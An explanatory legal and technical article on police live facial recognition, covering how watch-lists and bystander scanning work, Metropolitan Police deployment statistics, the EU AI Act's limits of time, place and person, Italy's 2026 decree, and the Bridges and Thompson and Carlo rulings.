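# Limits of time, place and person on facial recognition in public, and how watch-lists and the scanning of bystanders strain them

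## How does live facial recognition work, and what do the limits restrict?

Police use live facial recognition to look for particular people in a passing crowd. Cameras film a stretch of street, software compares each face with stored pictures of people the police want to find, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone who seems to match. London's Metropolitan Police began using the technique in 2016 and put it into full operation in January 2020, according to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court ruling on a challenge to the force's policy. At least 13 forces had used it by December 2025, when the British government published its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

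The rules usually limit each deployment in three ways. A temporal limit sets when it starts and ends, a geographic limit sets where the cameras stand, and a personal limit sets whose faces the software looks for. The European Union sets these limits in its AI Act, while British police forces set them largely in their own published policies. How much a limit can achieve depends on the stage of the process at which it applies.

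### From a photograph to an alert

Before switching on a camera, officers choose pictures of the people they are looking for, generally custody photographs, and load them into the software. The software measures the features of each face and converts the measurements into a string of numbers called a biometric template. The pictures and their templates make up the watch-list. Templates made by one product do not work in another. A force that changes its algorithm has to compute them all again from the original images, according to the *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) of Immigration Enforcement, a Home Office branch that looks for people returning to Britain in breach of deportation orders.

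Cameras on a van or a lamppost then cover a "zone of recognition", where faces come out sharp enough to measure. This zone is smaller than the area the camera films, so the software skips some of the people in the picture. The College of Policing's national guidance for police, *Live facial recognition*, describes the steps that follow. The software finds the faces in the video, computes a template for each one and compares it with the templates on the watch-list. Each comparison yields a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two faces are. If a score reaches the similarity threshold, which the police set beforehand, the software raises an alert. If none does, the software immediately and automatically deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face on the operator's screen.

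After an alert, officers compare the street image with the watch-list image, allowing for things like glare, a hat or a lowered head, and decide whether the two show the same person. They can dismiss the alert without speaking to anyone. If they approach the person, they talk to them, establish who they are and follow the usual police process. Holgate and Farbey record that the Metropolitan Police afterwards delete the watch-list within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days.

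Lowering the threshold helps the software find more of the people sought, but it also flags more strangers by mistake. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software used by the London and South Wales police. At the settings the forces used, according to *Police use of facial recognition*, it recognised 89% of the people on the watch-list, and the chance of a false alert on anyone else was at worst 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 images. A longer list raises that chance, other things being equal. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 in every deployment they logged between January and mid-October 2026. That number is a degree of likeness on the software's own scale, not a 64% probability that the match is right.

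### How this differs from unlocking a phone, or searching old footage

A phone that unlocks by face recognition compares one face with one stored face to check whether they match. This is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. Police searches use one-to-many comparison, in which the software compares a face with a whole collection to find out whose it is. The definition of biometric identification that accompanies *Recital 32* in the preamble to the EU AI Act is based on this comparison with a database of other people.

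British police run one-to-many searches in other settings too. In a retrospective search, software compares a face from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a witness's phone with stored photographs, such as the custody pictures in the Police National Database. A trained operator then looks through the most similar faces. Every force in England and Wales does this, and together they run thousands of searches a month. Officers in South Wales and Gwent can also photograph someone they are dealing with and use an app to search for a match, and the Metropolitan Police have announced a six-month trial of the same method.

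The College of Policing distinguishes live facial recognition from retrospective and app searches by whether a person chose to submit a particular image. The Metropolitan Police's retrospective system makes templates only of faces the user has selected or confirmed, while a live system makes a template of whoever walks into the zone. That is a large part of why EU lawmakers treat live recognition as especially intrusive. The EU AI Act raises concerns about the private life of "a large part of the population" and a feeling of constant surveillance. Another concern in the Act is that officers who must act on a result at once have little opportunity to check or correct it.

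### Where each limit acts

The limits on time and place apply before the software does anything, because they determine who walks past the camera. Two deployments from the first week of August 2026 show how much the choice of place can matter. Both are recorded in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's public log of its live facial recognition (LFR). At Marble Arch on 4 August, the cameras scanned an estimated 28,654 faces in 5 hours 37 minutes. At Leytonstone High Road the next day, they scanned 1,699 in 4 hours 8 minutes. The two watch-lists were almost the same length, at 18,086 and 18,145 entries.

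Under the College's guidance, the authorising officer should agree the date, time, location and duration in advance. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on existing street furniture at either end of the high street. Because these cameras stay in one place, their hours of operation are the main limit on how many people they scan. The force switches them on only during deployments, with officers on the ground, according to its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

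The personal limit applies later, by restricting which entries the software compares each template with. Even if the police cut a list of 17,000 entries to a single name, the software would still make a template of every face that came into the zone. A shorter list does reduce the number of alerts, true and false, and therefore the number of people officers approach.

Under the College's guidance, police should also have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone on the watch-list will be at the chosen place at the chosen time, which links the limits of time, place and person. This condition narrows the choice of street and hour considerably when police are looking for one man, but if the list has many thousands of names, almost any busy street in a large city would probably meet it.

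Whatever limits the police set, the software must measure and compare the face of everyone who passes in order to find the people on the watch-list. People scanned who are not on the list are bystanders, and the unavoidable scanning of them is called incidental capture. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, objects in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) that the police have to check "the face of every single person in the area". The police mainly respond that bystanders' data is deleted immediately. According to Holgate and Farbey, the courts held in an earlier case from South Wales that even this momentary processing interferes with the right to private life, and that automatic deletion was a "crucial" safeguard for people whom the police were not seeking.

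### Oxford Circus, 12 February 2026

According to the London log, the Metropolitan Police ran cameras at Oxford Circus, by the junction with Argyll Street, for 4 hours 46 minutes on 12 February 2026. The watch-list had 17,282 entries, and the cameras captured about 41,000 faces, a little over two a second. If the software compared every face with every entry, it made about 700 million comparisons. The system produced nine alerts, and officers confirmed all nine as correct. They arrested two people, dealt with one in some other way and took no action on the other six. There was about one alert for every 4,600 faces and one arrest for every 20,500.

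The log lists the place, date and duration, followed by the columns below. The explanations of true and false alerts are based on the glossary that Immigration Enforcement shares with the police.

| Column | Oxford Circus | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LFR Use Case | Crime Hotspot | The permitted purpose of the deployment; a crime hotspot is a small area in the top quarter of its district for crime or for growth in crime |
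| Watchlist Size | 17,282 | Entries on the watch-list |
| Min Threshold Setting | 0.64 | The similarity threshold |
| Total Alerts | 9 | Possible matches that the software reported |
| True Alerts Confirmed | 9 | Officers engaged the person and established that the match was right |
| True Alerts Unconfirmed | 0 | Officers judged the match right from the images, without confirming it in person |
| False Alerts Confirmed | 0 | Officers engaged the person and found that the match was wrong |
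| False Alerts Unconfirmed | 0 | Officers judged the match wrong from the images alone |
| False Alert Rate | 0% | False alerts as a share of all faces |
| Outcome: Arrest | 2 | Alerts that ended in an arrest |
| Outcome: Other | 1 | Alerts that led to some step other than arrest |
| No action | 6 | Alerts after which officers took no further step |
| Faces seen (estimate) | 41,000 | Faces the system processed |

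Court orders probably explain the six correct matches that led to no action, though the Metropolitan Police does not break the six down. Its policy allows people under certain court orders on the watch-list, as well as suspects and fugitives. People under these orders do nothing wrong by walking down Oxford Street if they keep to the terms. When an officer checks one of them and finds everything in order, the alert is correct but there is no action to record.

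The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by everyone who passes through the zone of recognition. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that dividing by all faces makes the software look much more accurate than it is. Its example, also from Oxford Circus, is a February 2020 deployment in which the cameras processed 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one true one. False alerts therefore made up 0.08% of the faces processed but seven in eight of the alerts. Both figures are correct. A passer-by can use the first to judge the chance of a mistaken alert, and an officer can use the second to decide how far to trust an alert. The 2026 deployment had no false alerts, so its rate is zero by either measure.

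The printed rates also contain errors. For Uxbridge on 1 October 2026, the log lists one false alert among 12,308 faces and gives the rate as 0.00008%. The correct rate is 0.008%, a hundred times higher.

Police can't ordinarily count the people on a watch-list who walk past without setting off an alert, because nobody knows they were there. To measure how often this happens, they put staff on a test watch-list and send them through the crowd.

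Most arguments about scale depend on the last column, which the Metropolitan Police label an estimate without explaining how they arrive at it. The figures appear to come from counting a sample and multiplying. Of the 21 entries for January 2026, 16 divide exactly by 15, whereas in a plain count one or two would do so by chance.

The figure probably also counts some people more than once, because the software deletes an unmatched template immediately and so cannot recognise the same person coming back. Someone who passes the cameras twice, whether on the same day or on different days, presumably adds two faces to the total. The false alert rate is calculated per face scanned, so it is probably lower than a rate per person would be.

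## What limits does the EU AI Act set on time, place and persons?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places. A member state may pass a law lifting the ban for any of three purposes listed in the Article, but police who scan under that law must keep to limits of time, place and person. In a country without such a law, police may not scan even in the most serious cases.

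The Article gives little detail. Most of what is known about how tight the limits are comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025 with many worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview of the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the Article differently.

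### What the ban covers

The ban applies only when five conditions all hold: a system identifies people remotely, someone uses it, the identification is live, the place is open to the public, and the purpose is law enforcement. If any condition is not met, the system generally falls under the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI, which permit it subject to duties such as human oversight. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the ban "narrowly tailored" for this reason.

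Article 5 applies to the use of facial recognition, so police may install facial recognition cameras in a railway station without permission under it, but they need permission each time they want to switch the recognition on. "Remotely" means that the people identified take no active part. Ceiling cameras in a metro station identify people remotely, even if a notice tells passengers about them, but a ticket gate where passengers step up to a sensor does not.

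Police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the software. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place. Searching a concert's footage after the concert is therefore a retrospective search, which the Act regulates separately and more loosely. Places open to the public include ticketed concert halls and, normally, streets leading to border crossing points, but not the crossing points themselves.

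The ban covers only law enforcement, and whether a search counts as law enforcement depends on who is behind it. A shopping mall that scans for shoplifters on its own behalf is outside the ban, although data-protection law may still prohibit the scanning. If the police entrust the mall with the same task, the ban applies.

### The three permitted purposes

A national law may allow live facial recognition where it is "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

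- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed crime, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence

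Annex II of the Act lists the crimes in 16 entries, including murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Each country defines its own crimes and sentences, so the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ between them.

The rules on threats are the only ones that do not mention a particular person. The Commission accepts that police who do not know where an attack will come may rely on these rules to follow several people in the same plot. But a raised national terror alert is not enough, because the threat has to be of an actual attack and rest on concrete circumstances. In the Commission's example, a former student plans to attack his old university, and the police know the target, the weapons and that the attack is imminent.

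A member state can permit all three purposes, some or none. It can also be stricter than the Act, for instance by leaving crimes off the list, but it cannot add purposes.

### Whom, where and for how long

Article 5(2) sets the personal limit: police may use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The Commission understands "confirm" to mean that police may start only when they are looking for specific people whom they have reason to believe are victims or are involved in one of the permitted cases. Police need a watch-list, which the Commission calls a reference database, but they need not know a suspect's name.

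The Commission asks for a clearly bounded area where there are indications that the event will happen, which should not normally be a whole city. The police may scan only for as long as the concrete indications justify, although they can apply for an extension. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

The examples below come from the guidelines.

| What police want to do | Commission's view | Reason |
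|---|---|---|
| Compare a shoplifter's face live with criminal databases | Banned | Shoplifting is not a listed crime |
| Scan a neighbourhood for one weekend to find a burglar | Banned | The target, area and period are clear, but burglary is not a listed crime |
| Scan the entrances to a city festival for people with outstanding warrants | Banned | Police have no reason to expect a particular person |
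| Scan the same festival for one man wanted for drug trafficking, whom they expect there | May be lawful | The search has a target and a reason for the place |
| Scan streets for general security and crime prevention | Banned | It watches everyone, with no limit in time |
| After a deadly attack on a Christmas market, scan the nearby station and the stations its trains go to | May be lawful | Terrorism is a listed crime |

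The burglary example shows that a search can be narrow in time, place and persons and still be illegal. A lawful area can also be large. In the Christmas market example, it may include several towns if the trains go there.

### An abducted child at a railway station

Suppose a man leads a seven-year-old boy away from his school at two in the afternoon, and a camera at the gate films the man's face. At half past three a ticket clerk at the main station recognises the boy from a police appeal, but by then the boy and the man have walked off towards the platforms. The police want to run live facial recognition at the station.

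All five conditions of the ban hold, so the police need an exception. Searching for an abducted child fits the first permitted purpose, provided the country has passed a law covering it. The Commission gives the similar example of a kidnapped child in a car and adds that the police must define a perimeter and a duration.

The watch-list would include the boy's photograph. If national law allows searches for kidnapping suspects, it could also include the still of the man, even though nobody knows his name. The police could not add every other missing child, or everyone in the region with a conviction for abduction, unless they had reason to connect those people with the station that afternoon.

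They would ask to scan the entrances, the concourse and the platforms. If the clerk remembers selling tickets to a particular town, they could probably add that town's station. The city's whole camera network would be hard to justify. They might ask for the hours until the last train leaves, and if the evening passes without a sighting, they would need new indications to continue.

A judge or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding, must approve the request before the search starts. The Act requires "objective evidence or clear indications" that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that it is limited to the time, area and people strictly necessary. The judge or authority weighs the harm to the boy if the cameras stay off against the effect on everyone who passes them. They would also ask whether something less intrusive would work, such as holding the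 trains while officers walk through them.

The police can switch the system on before getting authorisation only when it is objectively impossible to get approval first, for example if a train leaves in ten minutes. They must then request authorisation within 24 hours. This period generally runs from the first comparison, and the judge can check the time of that comparison in the system's logs.

Before using the system, police must also assess how it affects people's fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database. In an urgent case they can register it later, but the Article does not let them delay the assessment, so a force that has never done one could not lawfully start using the system, even then. The Commission had not yet published its template for these assessments when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its analysis.

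Officers must still check that an alert has identified the right person, because the Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. If the judge refuses the urgent request the next morning, the police must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The Commission says this includes the watch-list if the police built it for that search. Read literally, the duty also covers the match that led officers to the man, even if the boy is already safely home. The Commission suggests that a trustee could hold the data while the police appeal.

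Afterwards the police notify two national regulators, the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, which report to the Commission every year. The Commission then publishes its own yearly report, based on totals. The only figures the Article specifically requires are how many requests the authorities decided and with what result. The published report must leave out sensitive operational data, which the Commission says could include locations and the cameras police used. Readers could learn from these totals how often judges refuse requests, but probably not the details that London's log gives for each deployment.

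### Could a list of thousands qualify?

Article 5(2) refers to a targeted individual in the singular but sets no maximum length for a watch-list. The Commission comes closest to addressing this in its example of a police van outside a football stadium during a European Championship match. The van's watch-list includes suspects in crimes from the most serious down to fraud and burglary, people of interest to the intelligence services, and vulnerable people with mental illness. The Commission accepts that the Act would probably allow a search for some of them, but it calls the list "too unspecific" because nothing connects it with the match.

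The festival example leads to the same result. Some of the people on that list are wanted for drug trafficking, which is a listed crime, but the police may not scan "in the hope of finding wanted criminals and taking them off the streets". These lists are unlawful because the police lack a reason to look for these particular people at that place and time, not because the lists are long. The police could hardly have such a reason for each of several thousand people, except perhaps if a large terrorist group were planning an attack at a known place. The Commission allows a database of the group's members in that case.

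Two other passages in the guidelines are looser. In one, the Commission suggests that police could use the Schengen Information System, a Europe-wide database of police alerts, as the reference database for missing people. The list would then include far more people than the one the police are looking for, and the Commission does not explain how this fits with a single target. In the burglary example, officers make a composite picture of the suspect and load photographs of several people from the custody database who resemble it. The Commission describes this as a search for "a targeted suspect" and objects only because the offence is burglary. If the crime had been armed robbery, a lawful list might have included people whom nobody suspected of anything, because they resembled the picture.

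Even so, the Commission's reading would rule out the usual London deployment, such as the one at Oxford Circus, a site police chose for its crime figures. Police in the EU would have to drop nearly all of the 17,000 or so names on that deployment's watch-list, or show why they expected each person to be there that day.

### National laws

Italy passed an enabling law in September 2026. Before that, campaigners including the Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital-rights group, argued that police there could lawfully search only recorded footage, because no national law had set up an authorisation system.

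Padella reported in *AI Act all'italiana* (2026) that the government's draft let a public prosecutor authorise live identification for up to 15 days, renewable for another 15, and contrasted this with the Act's demand for strict limits. A 15-day ceiling does not in itself break the rule, since whoever authorises the search can grant a shorter period, such as two hours, but it permits scanning on a much larger scale than in the station example. A deployment as busy as Oxford Circus, running 12 hours a day, would scan about 1.5 million faces in 15 days.

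In a memo to the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of the Italian parliament, an expert also objected to the prosecutor's role, calling it the critical point in the article on preventive searches and searches for missing people. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about access to phone data that a prosecutor who takes part in an investigation is not independent enough to authorise such access. The Commission writes that similar considerations may apply to face scanning, including when an investigating judge supervises the police work in question.

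At the end of July a Commission spokesperson said that the Act clearly forbids using AI to monitor where people go in public, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The Italian government replied that it would respect EU law. A parliamentary committee then asked that the "competent magistrate" authorise live searches, according to Cinelli's *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera* (2026), but in Italy "magistrate" can mean a prosecutor or a judge. The final decree requires both to examine requests and rules out a permanent biometric archive, according to Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026). Police must delete images after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

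Italy's decree number 160 of 2026 took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The trade site Biometric Update covered it the next day in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026). The decree lets the police request the use of real-time facial recognition, but a judicial authority must still authorise it.

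In 2025 Hungary extended police facial recognition to petty offences, for which Article 5 would not allow live searches. According to the Act's preamble, Denmark, and to some extent Ireland, are not bound by these parts of Article 5 because of their opt-outs from EU cooperation on policing and justice.

The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, left the rules on live identification unchanged. The current text of Article 5, *Prohibited AI Practices*, has the same wording on face scanning as in 2024, alongside new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Omnibus indirectly affected police face scanning by postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now apply to it from 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).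 One of those duties is that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Until then, police must follow Article 5's weaker rule against relying on the system's output alone.

### Do the exceptions hollow out the ban?

Critics argue that the Act's ban on live scanning still permits it in practice. Police can install the cameras at any time, and will then always have some serious crime to point to. Even a search for one suspect means scanning every passer-by. The list of crimes is also broad. It includes drug trafficking, which is common enough that police in a large city could probably name a wanted dealer, and a place he is likely to visit, on most days of the year.

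Supporters of the exceptions point to cases like the boy at the station. The Act's preamble justifies the exceptions on the ground that a substantial public interest outweighs the risks, and it is hard to argue that police should leave the cameras off while an abducted child boards a train. Police also need a separate authorisation for each use, which makes routine use difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum regards the overlapping requirements as deliberate, "a feature, not a bug". In Italy, the ban applied by default for about 19 months because parliament and government had not yet produced a law.

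The supporters are more convincing on the exceptions, at least as the Commission reads them. Police who expect a dealer at a festival put one face on a list, and a judge has to approve the place and the hours. But a judge who approves every request, or accepts "the city centre" as a place where a dealer might turn up, could allow much of what the Commission wants to exclude.

The critics have a stronger case about what the definition leaves out. In 2021 a working paper of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, described the Act's proposed bans as "deliberately narrow". Padella argues that the Italian draft exploited this narrowness by having cameras collect images in advance and running facial recognition on them only after a crime. If so, the police would not need the exceptions, because they would be searching a recording.

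## When is a police policy clear enough about whom it seeks and where?

Britain has no Act of Parliament that, like Article 5, lists the purposes for which police may scan faces in the street. Forces rely mainly on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, so each has written most of its own limits on time, place and person. Because challengers have no statute on face scanning to cite, their main argument in the British cases has been that the forces' rules are too vague to restrain the police.

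The Court of Appeal accepted that argument in 2020, when Ed Bridges won a case against South Wales Police. Two High Court judges, sitting as a Divisional Court, rejected it in April 2026, when they dismissed a claim against the Metropolitan Police by Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch.

### What "in accordance with the law" means

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their private life. A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as preventing crime. Articles 10 and 11, on free expression and peaceful assembly, use the phrase "prescribed by law". Both sides in the 2026 case agreed that the two phrases about law raised the same question.

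The police need more than a legal power to act. Holgate and Farbey, the judges in the 2026 case, drew two further requirements from earlier rulings. The rules must be accessible, so that people can find and understand them, and foreseeable, so that people have an adequate idea of when, and on what conditions, the authorities may act.

The rules can be in a police policy rather than an Act of Parliament, if the policy operates within a framework of law and there are effective ways to enforce it. The police need not reveal where they will be on a given day. In a 1984 case about telephone tapping, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that people need not be able to predict when the police are likely to listen in, because they could then change their behaviour.

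The foreseeability test is meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption wrote that the reach of a power must not be "dependent on the will of those who apply it". Under the Terrorism Act 2000, officers could stop and search people on a "hunch", without suspecting them of anything, and in 2010 the European Court held that this breached Article 8. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to stop people and search them for knives and other weapons. Whoever authorised those searches needed evidence of a danger, and had to set an area and a period and record the grounds in writing.

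Proportionality is a separate question, which courts reach only if the rules pass the foreseeability test. Courts then decide whether what the interference achieves justifies it. A rule that police must scan every passenger at every station all day would be foreseeable, because officers would have no choice, but it would probably be disproportionate. Conversely, a force may use a vague power so sparingly that it does little harm to anyone and still breach Article 8, because its rules don't require that restraint. Bridges won his case on roughly this ground.

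### Bridges v South Wales Police

Bridges was not on a watch-list, and officers did not stop him. He lost at first, in 2019, when a Divisional Court held that scanning his face interfered with his private life, but that the Data Protection Act 2018, a national code of practice on surveillance cameras and the force's own documents together gave a clear enough framework. The court thought it neither necessary nor practical to specify, for example, which offences could justify putting someone on a watch-list.

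His barrister, Dan Squires, had argued that the police could not lawfully use the technique without these safeguards:

- a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought may be at the chosen place
- a restriction to places such as airports and large public gatherings
- a restriction of watch-lists to "serious criminals at large"
- rules on where the police may obtain watch-list images
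- clear rules on what they may do with biometric data and how long they may keep it

Automatic deletion of unmatched templates largely met the point about biometric data. Neither the Divisional Court nor the Court of Appeal considered any of the other four necessary. The European Commission, by contrast, reads something very like the first into Article 5 when it asks police for a reason to expect a particular person to be present. The College of Policing's guidance includes a version of it, but British courts have not made it a condition of lawful scanning.

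The Court of Appeal nevertheless found the South Wales rules too vague. It reasoned that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise its rules must be, and it considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping ordinary photographs but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints or DNA. The technique was new and automated, it used sensitive data, and most of the people it scanned were of no interest to the police. The rules had to specify who could be on a watch-list and where the cameras could go.

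The force's documents allowed officers to put people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people on a watch-list, and the judges regarded these criteria as objective. But officers could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges found too uncertain and subjective. An officer curious about a protest organiser or a neighbour could say that intelligence was required, and nobody could easily show that the category did not apply.

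No criteria governed where the force could use facial recognition. Data-protection law and the force's own policies required only that a deployment be necessary for a proper law-enforcement purpose, which would cover almost any street with some crime.

The judges declined to design a better policy for the force. They also rejected Bridges's proportionality argument, because they considered the effect on him negligible and would not multiply it by the number of other people scanned. South Wales Police said it would not appeal, according to the University of Essex's *Essex expertise informs facial recognition decision* (2020).

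This ruling required forces to write down whom they could seek and where, but the court did not say how strict those limits had to be.

### The Metropolitan Police's policy

Thompson and Carlo brought their case in May 2024, three months after officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge because the software had matched him with his brother. The Metropolitan Police had already decided to review its policy and asked the court to pause the case during the review. It accepted that parts of the old text could make the policy look more permissive than intended.

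After a new policy took effect on 11 September 2024, the claimants dropped their challenge to the old one, the force paid Thompson a settlement, and the case continued against the new policy. Big Brother Watch credits the litigation with removing broad watch-list categories, including "victims" and "associates" of listed people. Police may still list a victim of serious crime if specific intelligence indicates that the person is likely to be in the area.

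Every deployment must meet six conditions. It must have a permitted purpose, which the policy calls a "use case". The watch-list must follow the rules on people and the rules on images. The location must be permitted, an authorising officer must have found the deployment proportionate, and the police must meet publicity requirements, such as putting signs near the cameras.

| Use case | When police may deploy | Whom they may list | Where the cameras may go |
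|---|---|---|---|
| A: crime hotspot | An area about 300 to 500 metres across is in the top quarter of its police district for crime or growth in crime | Suspects the local command seeks for the hotspot's main types of offence; suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; offenders under public-protection arrangements | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres |
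| A: missing person hotspot | Intelligence or experience indicates that missing people are likely to be there | Every missing person the force is looking for | As for a crime hotspot |
| B: protective security | To protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence indicates is under threat | Nine categories, including people with terrorism convictions and suspects in crimes that threaten public safety | Within about 300 metres of the site or event, or near its transport access points |
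| C: specific intelligence | Intelligence indicates that an eligible person is likely to be at a particular place | That person, who may be a suspect in a serious crime, wanted by the courts, missing, vulnerable or a victim, among others | At that place |

Police relied on use case B at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November. Use case C comes closest to an Article 5 search, because the police start with a person and a reason to expect that person in a particular place. Crime hotspots were the deciding issue in the court case and are also the routine use. In the Metropolitan Police log, the first deployments of 2026, in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith, all come under crime hotspots.

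To find hotspots, the force lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon by how many crimes occurred there over three years, how harmful they were and on how many days they occurred, then adjusts the score for the neighbouring hexagons. Police may also rely on intelligence reports and "operational experience" to decide that an area is in the top quarter.

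The officer who applies for a deployment then selects the main types of offence at that hotspot from 11 groups, which include theft, drugs, sexual offences and immigration offences. The authorising officer must approve those types, which determine part of the watch-list.

The authorising officer also has to consider whether the deployment is likely to achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the result strikes a fair balance. Under the policy's guidance, for example, officers should treat clinics, schools and places of worship as sensitive, and should consider whether cameras near a demonstration would deter people from attending. The more people a deployment affects, the harder it should be to justify. A commander can suspend or end the deployment at any time.

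### Do "who" and "where" connect?

The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition and that it might be justified in some crowded places, such as football stadiums. They complained that the hotspot rules left officers free to choose almost any busy part of London in the hope that someone on the list would come past. Squires, who represented them too, did not name any missing safeguard this time, which Holgate and Farbey found "telling".

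He did object to the phrase "operational experience" as too subjective. The judges replied that the experience must indicate that crime in the area is in the top quarter for its district, or is rising fast enough to be. They took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of London, not one officer's hunch. That is a fair reading, but it leaves outsiders little to check when a designation rests on experience instead of crime figures, because the judges also held that the claimants were not entitled to a breakdown of such judgements.

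Experts for the two sides disagreed about how much of London the hotspot rules cover. The judges saw "no inherent link" between the size of the area and the lawfulness of the policy, so they found the claimants' estimates irrelevant. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) states, "The breadth of a power is not determinative." By this reasoning, a clear rule could pass the test even if it let police scan most of a city, while a power to scan a single street would fail if officers could use it as they pleased.

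The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public regulator that intervened in the case, wanted the judges to reconsider how intrusive the technique is because technology had moved on since Bridges and police were now processing the sensitive data of many thousands of people. If the judges had agreed, they would have had to demand more precise rules. They were not persuaded because the software still works in essentially the same way and the police have no interest in the passers-by.

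The claimants' main argument, made by Squires, was that nothing stopped the police from putting a man who lived and offended in south-west London on a watch-list for the north-east. The judges answered that "why", "who" and "where" are interlocking parts of the policy, and that the types of offence at a hotspot connect the people on the list with the place.

How strong the connection is depends on why someone is on the list. Suppose a man lives and shoplifts in Kingston, in south-west London, and the police plan a deployment at a crime hotspot in Walthamstow, in the north-east, where theft is one of the approved offence types. If only his local command is looking for him, the police should leave him off the Walthamstow list, because that category covers suspects sought by the command responsible for the deployment site. If he could be arrested for breaching a court order imposed after a theft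 conviction, they may list him, because the type of offence matches. If a court has issued a warrant for his arrest, they may list him at any crime hotspot in London.

Anya Proops, the barrister for the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, accepted in court that three categories have no link to the location: suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under public-protection arrangements. The judges held that other parts of the policy protected people against arbitrary use of these categories. Police may deploy at a crime hotspot only to find people on the list, and every deployment must be proportionate.

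They added that once the list can locate some people, adding others to it does not affect the rights of innocent passers-by. The scanning itself is the same either way, but a longer list makes false alerts more likely.

Categories not linked to the location may account for most of the names. The watch-lists for the four January deployments in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith had between 16,834 and 16,846 entries. If local offences had decided most of them, the lists would probably have differed by more than 12. The policy still passes the foreseeability test, because anyone who reads it can learn that a person wanted by the courts may be on any hotspot list. But the judges' link between "who" and "where" seems to do little to limit whom the police look for at a given hotspot.

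### What the judges left open

The claimants expressly did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. This may be partly because a Divisional Court has to follow the Court of Appeal, which in Bridges had given very little weight to the effect on people scanned in passing.

The judges also declined to examine what the police do in practice. Squires argued that the police had reused watch-lists, since lists used at different places were identical in length. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence, but said that the point, if it had any force, concerned how the police apply the policy, which was not the subject of the case. For the same reason they excluded Carlo's evidence that warning signs were inadequate and that officers had stopped people for covering their faces.

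Squires suggested that the police might deploy disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test, but they called his submissions on this "thin" and were not persuaded.

The judges refused to consider what might follow from permanent cameras, calling this speculation. According to Computer Weekly, the Metropolitan Police had begun their Croydon pilot, with 15 fixed cameras, in October 2025, three months before the hearing. The judges knew about these cameras, but the Court of Appeal had advised in Bridges against ruling on hypothetical future uses.

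William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, criticises the court case for this narrowness in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. He notes that nobody asked the court whether it was necessary to include the various types of offence. He calls the treatment of discrimination a "missed opportunity". Under the policy, authorising officers "should consider" the effect on particular groups, but he doubts that this would prevent a racially discriminatory choice of places. He also wants the force to amend the policy before permanent cameras spread, because it mainly deals with mobile deployments. He argues that the legality of the policy rests on an "incomplete legal analysis" until courts or Parliament take up such questions.

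Most of this criticism is about how the claimants framed their case. Judges in a judicial review decide the points the parties bring, and the claimants chose to bring only one. But Page is right that the ruling supports a narrower conclusion than its publicity might suggest. The court found that the police have written down whom they may seek and where, in terms that people can understand, but nobody asked it whether those terms are strict enough.

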